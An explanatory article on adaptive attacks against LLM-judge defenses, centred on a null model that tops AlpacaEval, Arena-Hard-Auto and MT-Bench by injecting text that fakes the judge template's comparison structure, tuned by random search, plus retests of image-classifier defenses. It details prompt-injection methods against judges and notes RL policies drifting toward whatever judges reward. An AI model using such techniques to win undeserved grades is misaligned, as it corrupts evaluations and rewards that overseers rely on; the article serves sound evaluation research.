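# Adaptive attacks that defeat published LLM-judge defenses

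## What is an LLM judge, and what makes an attack on its defenses adaptive?

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a task and one or more answers to it, and returns a score or a preference. Developers use LLM judges where no simple program can check an answer, such as a travel blog post, and where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

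Those figures describe ordinary chatbot answers. An attack on a judge is an answer built to win a grade it does not deserve, and a defense is any change to the judge or its surroundings meant to stop this. Researchers have published many defenses, usually with a test in which known attacks fail. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defense under test, with knowledge of how that defense works. This is a much harder test than replaying known attacks.

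### Running a judge

The operator of a judge starts with a judge template, a fixed prompt with blanks for the task and the answers. Software fills in the blanks, sends the prompt to the model and extracts the verdict from the reply. Zheng and colleagues' default template for grading a single answer contains instructions to evaluate qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth impartially, explain the evaluation briefly, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 in a set format. Their pairwise template has blanks for two answers and instructions to choose the better one or declare a tie.

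Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores scale easily but tend to shift when the operator changes the judge model. The two methods can also disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still fail to prefer the first in a direct comparison. The order of the answers also affects pairwise judges. When Zheng's team gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. A cautious operator therefore runs every comparison in both orders and counts a win only if the same answer wins twice.

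LLM judges have two main uses, both mentioned in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026). Their verdicts rank competing models on leaderboards and serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. During training, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, and the training procedure makes highly graded answers more likely in future. On a leaderboard, the attacker is a person who would gain from a high rank. In reinforcement learning, an attack can arise without anyone intending it, because optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the judge rewards.

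### One stream of text

Suppose an operator wants to grade short answers about geography. With the blanks filled, the judge might receive this:

> Grade the answer to the question below for accuracy, from 1 to 10. Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: Sydney. Reply with the grade only.

The operator controls all of this except one word, "Sydney", which comes from the candidate under test. The model receives the whole as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes its reply from all of them. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

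E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the material under evaluation, C is the context (usually the template), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. The candidate's text and the operator's instructions go into the same function as one input.

A competent judge will give "Sydney" a low grade. But the candidate could add a claim that a panel of geographers has already confirmed the answer, or text that looks like the end of the answer and the start of new instructions. The candidate has then changed the text that determines the grade without changing the template. Many templates put labels around each answer to mark where it starts and stops. The labels help, but they are also text, so a candidate can imitate them in an answer.

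Answers can sway an LLM judge even when nobody is attacking it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten math questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but made a mistake when it saw the candidates' answers. Asking it to solve each problem before grading cut the failures to 6, though it still often copied the candidates' mistakes. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved each problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the candidates' answers, and the researchers then added its solution to the grading prompt as a reference.

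The same team also tried a simple deliberate attack. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These judges date from 2023 and later models grade better, but the input still has the same form. In their 2026 survey, Al Masoud and colleagues define a judge as one model applied to the samples and the evaluation context together.

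### Three benchmarks

Much of the research on attacking judges uses three public benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a judge attached.

MT-Bench, from Zheng's team, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 scores a model's answer in each turn from 1 to 10, and the model's result is the average of its 160 scores.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself.

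Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) drew Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 harder prompts from 200,000 real user queries (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). The judge compares each answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled (LC) win rate, because its judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by asking the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the answers and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if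 both answers had been equally long. After this correction, the win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed requests.

Dubois's team anticipated one attack on the method. A builder could deliberately cut a model's answers short on instructions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the poor result to length and correct for it. The team added a mild penalty on the length coefficient to block this. The penalty targets only that manipulation, and a null model, which returns the same text whatever it is asked, later reached the top of all three benchmarks with a different attack.

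### The defenses

Most published defenses belong to one of six families, and some systems combine several.

- Filters inspect an answer before the judge grades it and reject suspicious text. A perplexity filter, for example, rejects text that a reference language model finds too improbable.
- Prompt wording changes the template, for instance by warning the judge to disregard any instructions inside an answer.
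- Secrecy withholds the template or another part of the system from the attacker.
- Random perturbation alters the answer or the prompt slightly at each grading, so that finely tuned attack text may lose its effect.
- Committees combine the verdicts of several judges.
- Training fine-tunes the judge on examples of attacks so that it learns to reject them, which produces a hardened judge.

All of these address an attacker who acts after the judge is in place. The threat models discussed below exclude poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the judge's training data.

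### Threat models

No defense can stop an attacker who can do anything, such as rewrite the leaderboard's files. A claim that a defense works therefore needs a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can reach and change, and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain how to apply this idea from computer security to machine learning, mainly to image classifiers facing adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err. They argue that without a threat model, a defense is either impossible or trivial to refute. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

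What counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. Against a pairwise judge, the attacker may want a high win rate over the baseline. When answers are either right or wrong, the attacker wants the judge to accept a wrong one. The judge's false-positive rate is then the share of wrong answers it accepts under attack, out of those it rejected without the attack.

An attacker may know about the defense as well as the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or conceal: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and any randomness at test time. The attacker may know the actual random values or only their distribution. In a compelling threat model, according to the paper, the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the system.

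*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. An attacker with the model's weights can compute how each change to the input would shift the output. An attacker who sees output probabilities can tell whether a change helped a little, even when the verdict stays the same. An attacker who sees only the verdict gets the least information and usually needs more attempts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" setting, in which the attacker has no knowledge of the system and no direct access to it.

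The limits on what an attacker may change are different for judges than for images. Image research usually allows only tiny changes to a real picture, so that its true label stays the same. A leaderboard contestant can submit any answer, including text that ignores the question, but cannot edit the template, the task or the rival answer. A replacement test sets the same limits, so the attack text can be the whole answer. An append-only test is stricter because the attacker can only add text to a wrong answer, without changing the original wording.

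Researchers disagree most about the attacker's budget. A well-known search method for attacking language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of 20 tokens. A contestant who pays for each query might give up long before that. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* counts computational effort among the attacker's limits, arguing that practical constraints make the threat model more realistic. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker large resources because they want to know whether a defense works at all, and they do not regard a few days of computing on commodity hardware as a real barrier. Their position suits judges better when the prize is large or the judge's weights are public, since queries to a private copy require only computing time. A defender may still claim protection against an attacker with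 fewer resources, provided the threat model states the budget as a number.

A tester who accepts a threat model has to stay within it. If a defense's designers claim only that it stops attacks that append text to an answer, an attack that replaces the whole answer shows a limit on the defense's usefulness but does not refute their claim.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. The modern form of his principle is that everything except the key may be public. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that evaluators should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. Real attackers often know less, so this assumption can be pessimistic. But overestimating attackers is safer than underestimating them, because a defense that withstands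 a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but not necessarily the reverse.

The principle allows small secrets if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker can't work them out by querying the system. For example, a defense can rely on new random numbers for each input, but not on a single random value added to every output, because anyone who can predict the original output can recover that value by subtraction.

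It is unclear whether a defense can rely on keeping its judge template secret. Writing a new template takes minutes, but Gu and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt can make a judge's results unstable, so a leaderboard that replaces its template may have to regrade every earlier entry. Experiments are needed to test whether an attacker can uncover the template through queries or succeed without knowing it.

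### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

For example, an operator might collect fifty known attack answers, find the phrases that recur in them, and build a filter that rejects any answer containing one of those phrases.

The operator tests the filter on the fifty answers. It rejects them all, so the operator reports an attack success rate of zero. These attacks are static, meaning that the attackers fixed them before the filter existed or chose them without regard to it. Here the test is also circular, because the list came from the same fifty answers.

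Next, someone tunes an attack answer on another judge that has no filter, then submits it here. This is a transferred attack, found on one judge, template or set of tasks and used on another. It may succeed if its wording misses the list and fails otherwise, but we learn little from either outcome about what a determined attacker could do.

An adaptive attacker knows which phrases the filter rejects and looks for wording that avoids them but has the same effect on the judge. The attacker tests and revises this wording until it gets past both the filter and the judge, so the filter adds a few revisions to the attacker's work.

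An attack can be both transferred and adaptive. For example, an attacker can build a private copy of the judge with the same filter, tune an answer against that copy, and then submit the answer to the real system. The attack is transferred because the answer was tuned on a copy, and adaptive because the tuning took the defense into account.

Carlini and colleagues consider testing a defense against non-adaptive attacks necessary but of "very limited utility", and many published defenses have failed when retested, which supports their view. Running a well-known attack program with its default settings doesn't count as an adaptive test either, because its developers tuned those settings against earlier defenses.

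### Robustness as a worst case

Robustness is the defended judge's error under the strongest attack that the threat model allows. For a task t, let A(t) be the set of undeserving answers the attacker could submit. Let err(t, a) equal 1 if the judge gives answer a the verdict the attacker wants, and 0 if it does not. The worst-case error is then

R = average over tasks t of [ maximum over a in A(t) of err(t, a) ]

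This follows Carlini and colleagues' definition for classifiers, with a wrong verdict in place of a wrong label. If the defense involves randomness, err is the probability of a wrong verdict.

A test with a fixed attack supplies one answer for each task and averages the results. On each task, the error from that answer is at most the maximum over all permitted answers, so the average cannot exceed R, the worst-case error for the tasks in the test. The measured success rate of any fixed attack is therefore a lower bound on R. If the fifty old attacks fool the judge on 3 tasks out of 100 and an adaptive attack later fools it on 60, the first measurement was correct, but it established only that R was at least 3%.

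An attacker who uses a constant answer must also choose one text for all tasks. The maximum is then taken outside the average, so the result is at most R. An attacker who can write a new answer for each task can do at least as well, so a high win rate for a null model is already strong evidence of a weak judge.

Computing R exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible answers of just 20 tokens. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini's team calculate that a million random trials have a chance of just under 0.1% of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials. In practice, evaluators search for the strongest attack they can find, and a low success rate is convincing only to the extent that they searched hard.

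A low R also doesn't show by itself that a defense works, since a judge that rejects every answer has an R of zero. Any robustness figure therefore needs to be accompanied by benign accuracy, which measures how well the defended judge grades answers that contain no attack.

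## How can a model that always gives the same answer top a leaderboard?

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built null models, each of which returns one fixed text for every task. These models matched or beat the scores of the best real models on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. The paper came out in October 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2025. Its first author, Xiaosen Zheng, is not the Zheng who led the MT-Bench paper.

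The attacker in this study wants a high rank to publicize a newly released model. The attacker can send text to the judge through the provider's interface and read the result, but has no access to the judge's weights. The researchers also assumed that the test tasks were secret, although all three benchmarks publish them, so cheating would be easier in practice. The attacker knows the judge templates, which are also public, and can put any text in the answer slot. This is therefore a replacement test with the added constraint that the attacker must use the same text for every task.

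The judge on all three benchmarks was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. An older GPT-4 wrote the baseline answers for Arena-Hard-Auto.

### Persuasion fails

The obvious way to cheat is to praise the answer. The researchers used ChatGPT to write persuasive texts and compared 16 of them, none of which responded to the task. Some ordered the judge to return a particular verdict. Others claimed to meet a list of quality criteria, or said that a lead evaluator or a new rubric required a high grade.

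With GPT-4 as the judge, these texts had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval. A human grader would have given them zero, so GPT-4 was almost as reliable as a person on this test. But the test established only a lower bound on the judge's worst-case error, and the true value was far higher. An operator who stopped testing here could have wrongly reported that the judge resists manipulation.

### A counterfeit comparison

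The successful attack depends on the layout of the judge template. AlpacaEval's template has a heading for the instruction and another for the answers, followed by two slots, the first labeled "m" and the second "M". Punctuation marks show where each answer starts and stops. The template ends with an instruction to reply with only the label of the better model.

The null model's text begins with a copy of the punctuation that closes an answer, so the answer appears to end there. It then contains an instruction to disregard the earlier answers, followed by a second, fake comparison under headings copied from the template. The task in the fake comparison is to output nothing, and both answers are empty. The template's real closing request comes next, and the judge applies it to the fake comparison instead of the real one.

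The persuasive texts were meant to change the judge's opinion of an answer, while this structured text changes which task the judge considers and which answers it compares. The judge may then reason sensibly about the wrong material. Zheng and colleagues attribute the effect to confusion in the judge's syntactic analysis of the template. They inferred this from how the verdicts changed with the text, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's internal computation.

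The other two benchmarks have different templates, so the researchers wrote a different text for each. Arena-Hard-Auto's template instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the candidates, as a precaution against copying their mistakes. The null model's text for this benchmark imitates the end of the real comparison, including a verdict of a tie, then starts a new comparison with instructions to skip writing an answer. In MT-Bench, where there is no rival answer, the text closes the slot for the answer, adds a low grade as if the judge had finished, and starts a new grading exercise whose question again asks for no output.

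### Surviving a change of order

Swapping the order of the answers, the published remedy for position bias (a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position), should have weakened the attack. AlpacaEval's software puts the two answers in random order for each task, and Arena-Hard-Auto uses both orders, so an attack that works in only one position should lose about half its effect.

The researchers designed the structured text to win in both positions, and it does so in two ways. Suppose the real task asks for the capital of Australia and the baseline model answers "Canberra".

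In the default order, the baseline's answer, "Canberra", comes first and the null model's text comes second, under the label "M". The null model's text contains a fake comparison between two empty answers, neither better than the other. GPT-4 tends to choose the first answer in such a case, and the fake comparison labels its first answer "M". The judge therefore returns "M", and the null model wins.

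In the swapped order, the null model's text comes first, under the label "m". The counterfeit comparison now comes before the baseline's answer, "Canberra", so that answer seems to belong to the counterfeit comparison, under the label "M". The counterfeit task was to output nothing, so "Canberra" violates the instruction and the empty answer labelled "m" follows it. The judge therefore returns "m", and the null model wins again.

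Swapping fails here because the operator can only exchange the two real slots. The counterfeit answers are part of the attacker's text, so their order stays the same in both runs. In the default order, the attack even exploits the position bias that swapping was meant to cancel.

The scores confirm that the attack works in both positions. If the random draw splits AlpacaEval's tasks evenly between the two positions, a text that always won in one and always lost in the other would score 50%. The strongest null model had a raw win rate of 76.9%, so even if it won every comparison in its better position, it must have won about 54% in the other.

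### Random search

The structured text alone reached an LC win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval. To improve it, the researchers added a string of tokens, which they call a prefix, and tuned it by random search. This method needs no access to the judge's weights. It repeats a loop of three operations:

- Change: pick one position in the prefix at random and replace the token there with a random token from the vocabulary.
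- Query: put the new text through the judge on a set of practice tasks and measure how likely the judge is to choose the null model.
- Keep: retain the change if the total result is at least as good as the best so far, and undo it otherwise.

The quantity that the search tries to lower is a loss, summed over the N practice tasks:

L(s) = −log p₁(s) − log p₂(s) − … − log p_N(s)

Here s is the prefix and p_j(s) is the probability that the judge picks the null model on practice task j. Because of the logarithm, a very low probability on one task raises the loss sharply. If the null model has a 60% chance on each of two practice tasks, the loss is about 1.02, using natural logarithms. A new token that raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to 30% leaves the average at 60% but raises the loss to about 1.31, so the search rejects it. The search therefore favours a prefix that works on all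 the practice tasks, which the attacker needs because the same text has to work on unseen test tasks.

The search used practice tasks from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and never used the benchmarks' own tasks. It ran for 384 steps on 10 practice tasks for AlpacaEval, 96 steps on 8 tasks for Arena-Hard-Auto, and 64 steps on 4 tasks for MT-Bench. At one judgment per task per step, the totals are 3,840, 768 and 256 judgments, or double that if each pairwise step covers both orders. These are a small fraction of the 256,000 queries that the well-known token search uses, largely because the search started from structured text that already won often.

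### The scores

The table compares the null models with the best scores the researchers had recorded before 1 October 2024. AlpacaEval's leaderboard separates verified entries from other community entries, and the table gives the best of each.

| Entry | AlpacaEval LC win rate | AlpacaEval raw win rate | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
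| Best community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |
| Null model, structured text | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, structured text and search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

The clearest result is on AlpacaEval, where the null model with search beat the best verified model by 29 percentage points on the length-controlled win rate, the leaderboard's main measure. It also beat the best community entry by 8 points, although that entry had a slightly higher raw win rate.

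On Arena-Hard-Auto, the null model scored about the same as the best real model. The 0.4-point difference is well within the 95% confidence intervals, which extend between one and two points either side of each score. The null model's answer was 205 tokens long, compared with an average of 662 for the real model.

The MT-Bench score calls for more caution because the researchers report only the first turn of each conversation, while the benchmark's standard result averages two turns. The 8.96 comes from a public leaderboard, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Even so, the judge failed by giving 9.55 out of 10 to an answer that ignores every question.

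### Why length control raised the score

AlpacaEval's length correction, the other published safeguard in place, was introduced because the judge favoured long answers. Snorkel AI, whose model had ranked high on the leaderboard, noticed this bias. The reward model it had used in training also favoured long answers and had pushed its model towards writing them. The company asked the maintainers to adjust for length, and its model's score then fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

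The regression that Dubois and colleagues fitted gives the probability that the judge prefers an evaluated model m to the baseline b on an instruction x as

P(m wins on x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d_x / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Inside the brackets are three terms:

- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in strength between the model and the baseline.
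- φ · tanh(d_x / s) is the effect of length. Here d_x is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length influences the verdict. The function tanh flattens out at both ends, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x allows for the difficulty γ_x of the instruction, which may affect the two models differently.

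The LC win rate leaves out the length term and averages the rest over all instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%, as with an ordinary win rate. Dubois's team estimated each instruction's difficulty from the whole leaderboard, then fitted the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change the other models' scores.

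A short answer that the judge likes has a negative length difference d_x. If longer answers do better in the regression, φ is positive, so the length term is negative and lowers the predicted chance of winning. The correction removes this term, which raises the chance again, on the assumption that being short had hurt the answer's chances.

The length correction raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% (raw) to 86.5% (LC). If we treat all tasks as alike, that is an increase of about two thirds of a unit in log-odds, from 1.20 (the natural logarithm of 76.9/23.1) to 1.86. Without search, the correction raised the win rate more, from 59.5% to 76.8%.

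The length correction also raises the scores of real models that give short answers. On the March 2024 leaderboard, it raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4%. The adjustment makes sense for those models because a concise answer may well be as good as a long one. It also increased the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. That estimate isn't useful for the null model, because its text wins by imitating the template and wouldn't be a better answer if it were longer.

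Dubois's team also measured the truncation trick that their penalty targets. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. The correction raised this to 25.9% without the penalty on φ and to 12.2% with it, so the penalty removed most of the gain but still left the attacker 8.5 points above the raw rate.

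The null model does not need that trick, since it already wins most comparisons before any correction. Its success does not refute Dubois and colleagues, who wrote that they did not aim to solve other problems with LLM judges. A length-controlled score should not be read as protection against cheating in general.

The length correction is incomplete even for cooperative models. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a model based on Llama-3-8B varied between 23% and 29% under different length instructions.

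### Which parts of the attack matter

The null model combines a tuned prefix with structured text that fakes a comparison. The attack needed the structured text to work against GPT-4, since random search on a string of tokens alone made little progress against that judge on AlpacaEval.

Zheng and colleagues also adapted three earlier attacks on LLM judges to the null-model setting. The first uses a language model to write manipulative answers and reached an LC win rate of 0.6%. The second searches for effective words in an English word list and scored 0.0%. The third was designed to follow the judge's gradients, which show how each change to the input would shift the output. GPT-4's provider does not expose gradients, so the researchers used random search instead, and this attack also scored 0.0%. All three attacks failed against GPT-4 in this setting, but that is weak evidence about how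 well they work in their own settings, where some of them add text to a real answer.

The attack worked much better when the structured text imitated the template more closely. The researchers tested two simpler versions based on the same idea, which leave out some of the headings and set phrases copied from the template. The simplest had an LC win rate of 16.9% and the intermediate one 38.8%, against 76.8% for the full version. A tester who had tried only the simplest version would have underestimated the weakness by a factor of more than four on LC win rate, and about ten on raw win rate (5.8% against 59.5%).

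### Other judges

The team next replaced GPT-4 with four judges whose weights are public. They first checked that the two Llama-3 models could judge adequately by comparing their verdicts with about 2,500 human annotations. Llama-3-70B agreed with the human majority 68.8% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4's 69.2%. Llama-3-8B agreed 56.0% of the time, close to ChatGPT's rate.

The next table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval for the null model and, for comparison, for the real answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

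| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo's real answers | Null model, structured text | Null model, structured text and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.1% | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 30.5% | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 43.9% | 0.1% | 95.3% |

The structured text barely worked against these judges without search, but with search it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's real answers by a wide margin on every judge. The search against the Llama judges was longer than the one against GPT-4, with 8 practice tasks and 8,192 steps, or about 65,000 judgments. The team ran private copies of the judges on eight graphics processors and completed its experiments within a few hours.

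An attack tuned to Llama-3-70B as the judge won 95.1% of the time, even though the model's ordinary verdicts matched human opinion about as well as GPT-4's and the text that fooled GPT-4 almost never won against it. Neither accuracy on ordinary answers nor resistance to a transferred attack had predicted this vulnerability.

Not seeing the test tasks lowered the attacker's LC win rate by less than five points. When the researchers ran the search directly on AlpacaEval's instructions, the rate rose from 95.4% to 99.8% with Llama-3-8B as the judge, and from 95.1% to 99.4% with Llama-3-70B. A prefix tuned on eight public instructions worked almost as well on 805 unseen ones because the attack exploits the template, which stays the same for every task.

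Moving a finished text from one judge to another is much harder. When the researchers transferred the structured text from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, it won 13.5% of comparisons after length control. The version with search, which was stronger on GPT-4, won only 0.4%, probably because the search had fitted its tokens to the peculiarities of GPT-4 and these tokens got in the way on another model. The four judges in the table had looked just as safe before the search, and the researchers did not run a new search against GPT-3.5, so we can't judge from the 0.4% whether GPT-3.5 is robust.

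### Would a better judge help?

Across several judges in this study, the structured text worked better on those that were better at following instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval's own LC win rate. Of the two Llama-3 judges, only the larger one reacted noticeably to the structure, and only in the swapped order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may fail to follow the instructions hidden in the answer, in which case some resistance to the attack would come from poor comprehension.

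This trend comes from a small number of models released by 2024, and it describes the structured text before any search. Developers may have trained later models to be less likely to follow instructions inside an answer. The published scores are firm evidence about a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a few smaller models of the period, but it would take a new experiment to learn whether a retuned attack would work as well on judges from 2025 or 2026.

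A second limit is that the cheat is easy to spot. Anyone who opened the null model's answers would find the same text 805 times, made up of template headings and, in the version with search, scraps of code and random words. Even a program that looked for duplicate answers would catch it. However, developers use automatic benchmarks to avoid reading hundreds of answers.

A serious cheat would also have no reason to submit a null model, because they could attach the adversarial text to real answers, which would differ from task to task and begin with something relevant. When the researchers did this with GPT-3.5's answers, the win rates started high and rose above 90% as the search continued. They chose the constant answer because it is the harder case and because none of its score can come from the quality of the answer, which makes the failure clear. They describe the work as a proof of concept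 and suggest that an attacker could use language models to write less conspicuous texts, but they did not demonstrate this. They tested perplexity filters and several other defenses on the null model, with mixed results.

### What the maintainers did

The team openly submitted its null model to the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In the discussion of the submission on the benchmark's GitHub repository (xszheng2020, 2024), maintainer Yann Dubois asked the team to include the word "adversarial" in the entry's name and to put the constant text in a file where people could find it. He accepted the submission on 23 October 2024. These conditions prevent readers from mistaking this entry for a real model, but they don't protect against a competitor who cheats without disclosing it.

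According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the null model ranks at the top of the leaderboard data, and the maintainers last updated the official leaderboard on 27 December 2024. In August 2025 they added an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its scores are not comparable with those on the published leaderboard. Work on the benchmark seems to have stopped after that. On 2 August 2026, OpenTrain, a site that checks whether research code is still usable, found that AlpacaEval's code had not changed for 358 days.

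Arena-Hard's maintainers moved to version 2.0, with a new set of judgments, according to the history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, a tool for browsing the benchmark's results. If a benchmark changes its judge or template, an attacker may have to write and tune a new text, as the poor transfer to GPT-3.5 suggests. The original attack needed only a small number of queries, so tuning a new one might not take many either.

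AlpacaEval's documentation, as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, recommends the benchmark for quick tests during development but advises against replacing human evaluation with it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. A developer who uses it privately has no motive to cheat. The null model matters most when an entrant gains from a high score and nobody reads the answers.

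## Why did so many published machine-learning defenses fail when they were retested?

AlpacaEval's safeguards failed against an attack that its maintainers had not tried. Researchers who studied image classifiers already knew this pattern well. Between 2017 and 2020, three groups retested a total of 32 published defenses and detectors and defeated most of them. They also explained what each original test had missed, so their work is useful for evaluating judge defenses.

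An image attack changes an image's pixels slightly until the classifier mislabels it. The size of the change is called the distortion. Most attacks follow a gradient. The attacker's program computes how each pixel affects the loss, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that makes the desired error more likely, and repeats.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject these examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten such detectors from seven papers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color pictures of ten kinds of object).

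Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Some of the original tests relied on two quick, weak attacks. One detector, a neural network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of these attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural pictures.

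All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of them trains the classifier to put adversarial examples in an extra category. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who was unaware of it, but an informed attacker succeeded every time with 10% more distortion. Keeping the trained model secret hardly helped, because an attacker who trained a copy on different data still succeeded 98% of the time.

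Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Its designers had found that adversarial digits differed statistically from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edge pixels, which are almost always zero in natural MNIST images but which the attacks had changed slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such empty border.

The most resistant detector runs the same picture many times with random parts of the network switched off and raises an alarm if the predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They could have reported the defense as robust, but they looked for the reason the attack had failed and found that the scale of their loss varied too much for the search to work. When they averaged the loss over several fixed random settings,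 the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector forced a fivefold increase in distortion on CIFAR-10, though the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten that they did not completely break.

### Obfuscated gradients

As that first attempt showed, an attack can fail because its search method doesn't work, even though the errors it is looking for are still there. Suppose a spam filter computes a suspicion score from a number x, which the sender can set anywhere from 0 to 1:

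s(x) = 1 − x

The filter blocks a message if its score is above 0.5. A spammer's message that starts at x = 0.23 has a score of 0.77. The slope of s is −1, so raising x lowers the score. The spammer's program uses the slope to choose this direction and raises x in small steps until the message gets through.

The operator then adds a defense that rounds x down to one decimal place before computing the score. For every x from 0.2 to just under 0.3, the score is now 0.8. The slope is zero, so the program has no direction to follow and stops. The operator records an attack success rate of zero, but a message with x = 0.6 still scores 0.4 and gets through.

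The spammer can get around this in several ways. They can compute the score with rounding but take the slope from the formula without it. They can try a bigger step, from 0.23 to 0.33, which lowers the score to 0.7. They can also tune the message on a private copy of the filter that has no rounding.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner gave this effect its name and described three causes:

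- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use randomness. The gradient from a single run is then a poor guide to the next run.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense chains many computations together, which shrinks or inflates the gradient until it is useless.

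Athalye's team examined the nine defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team circumvented six of these completely and the seventh partially, with a 45% success rate. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers said they had not intended it as a defense.

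The team's test of "thermometer encoding" closely resembles the spam example. This defense replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which removes the gradient. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye's team took the gradient from a smooth approximation instead. The designers also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. In the retest, the combination reached 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone.

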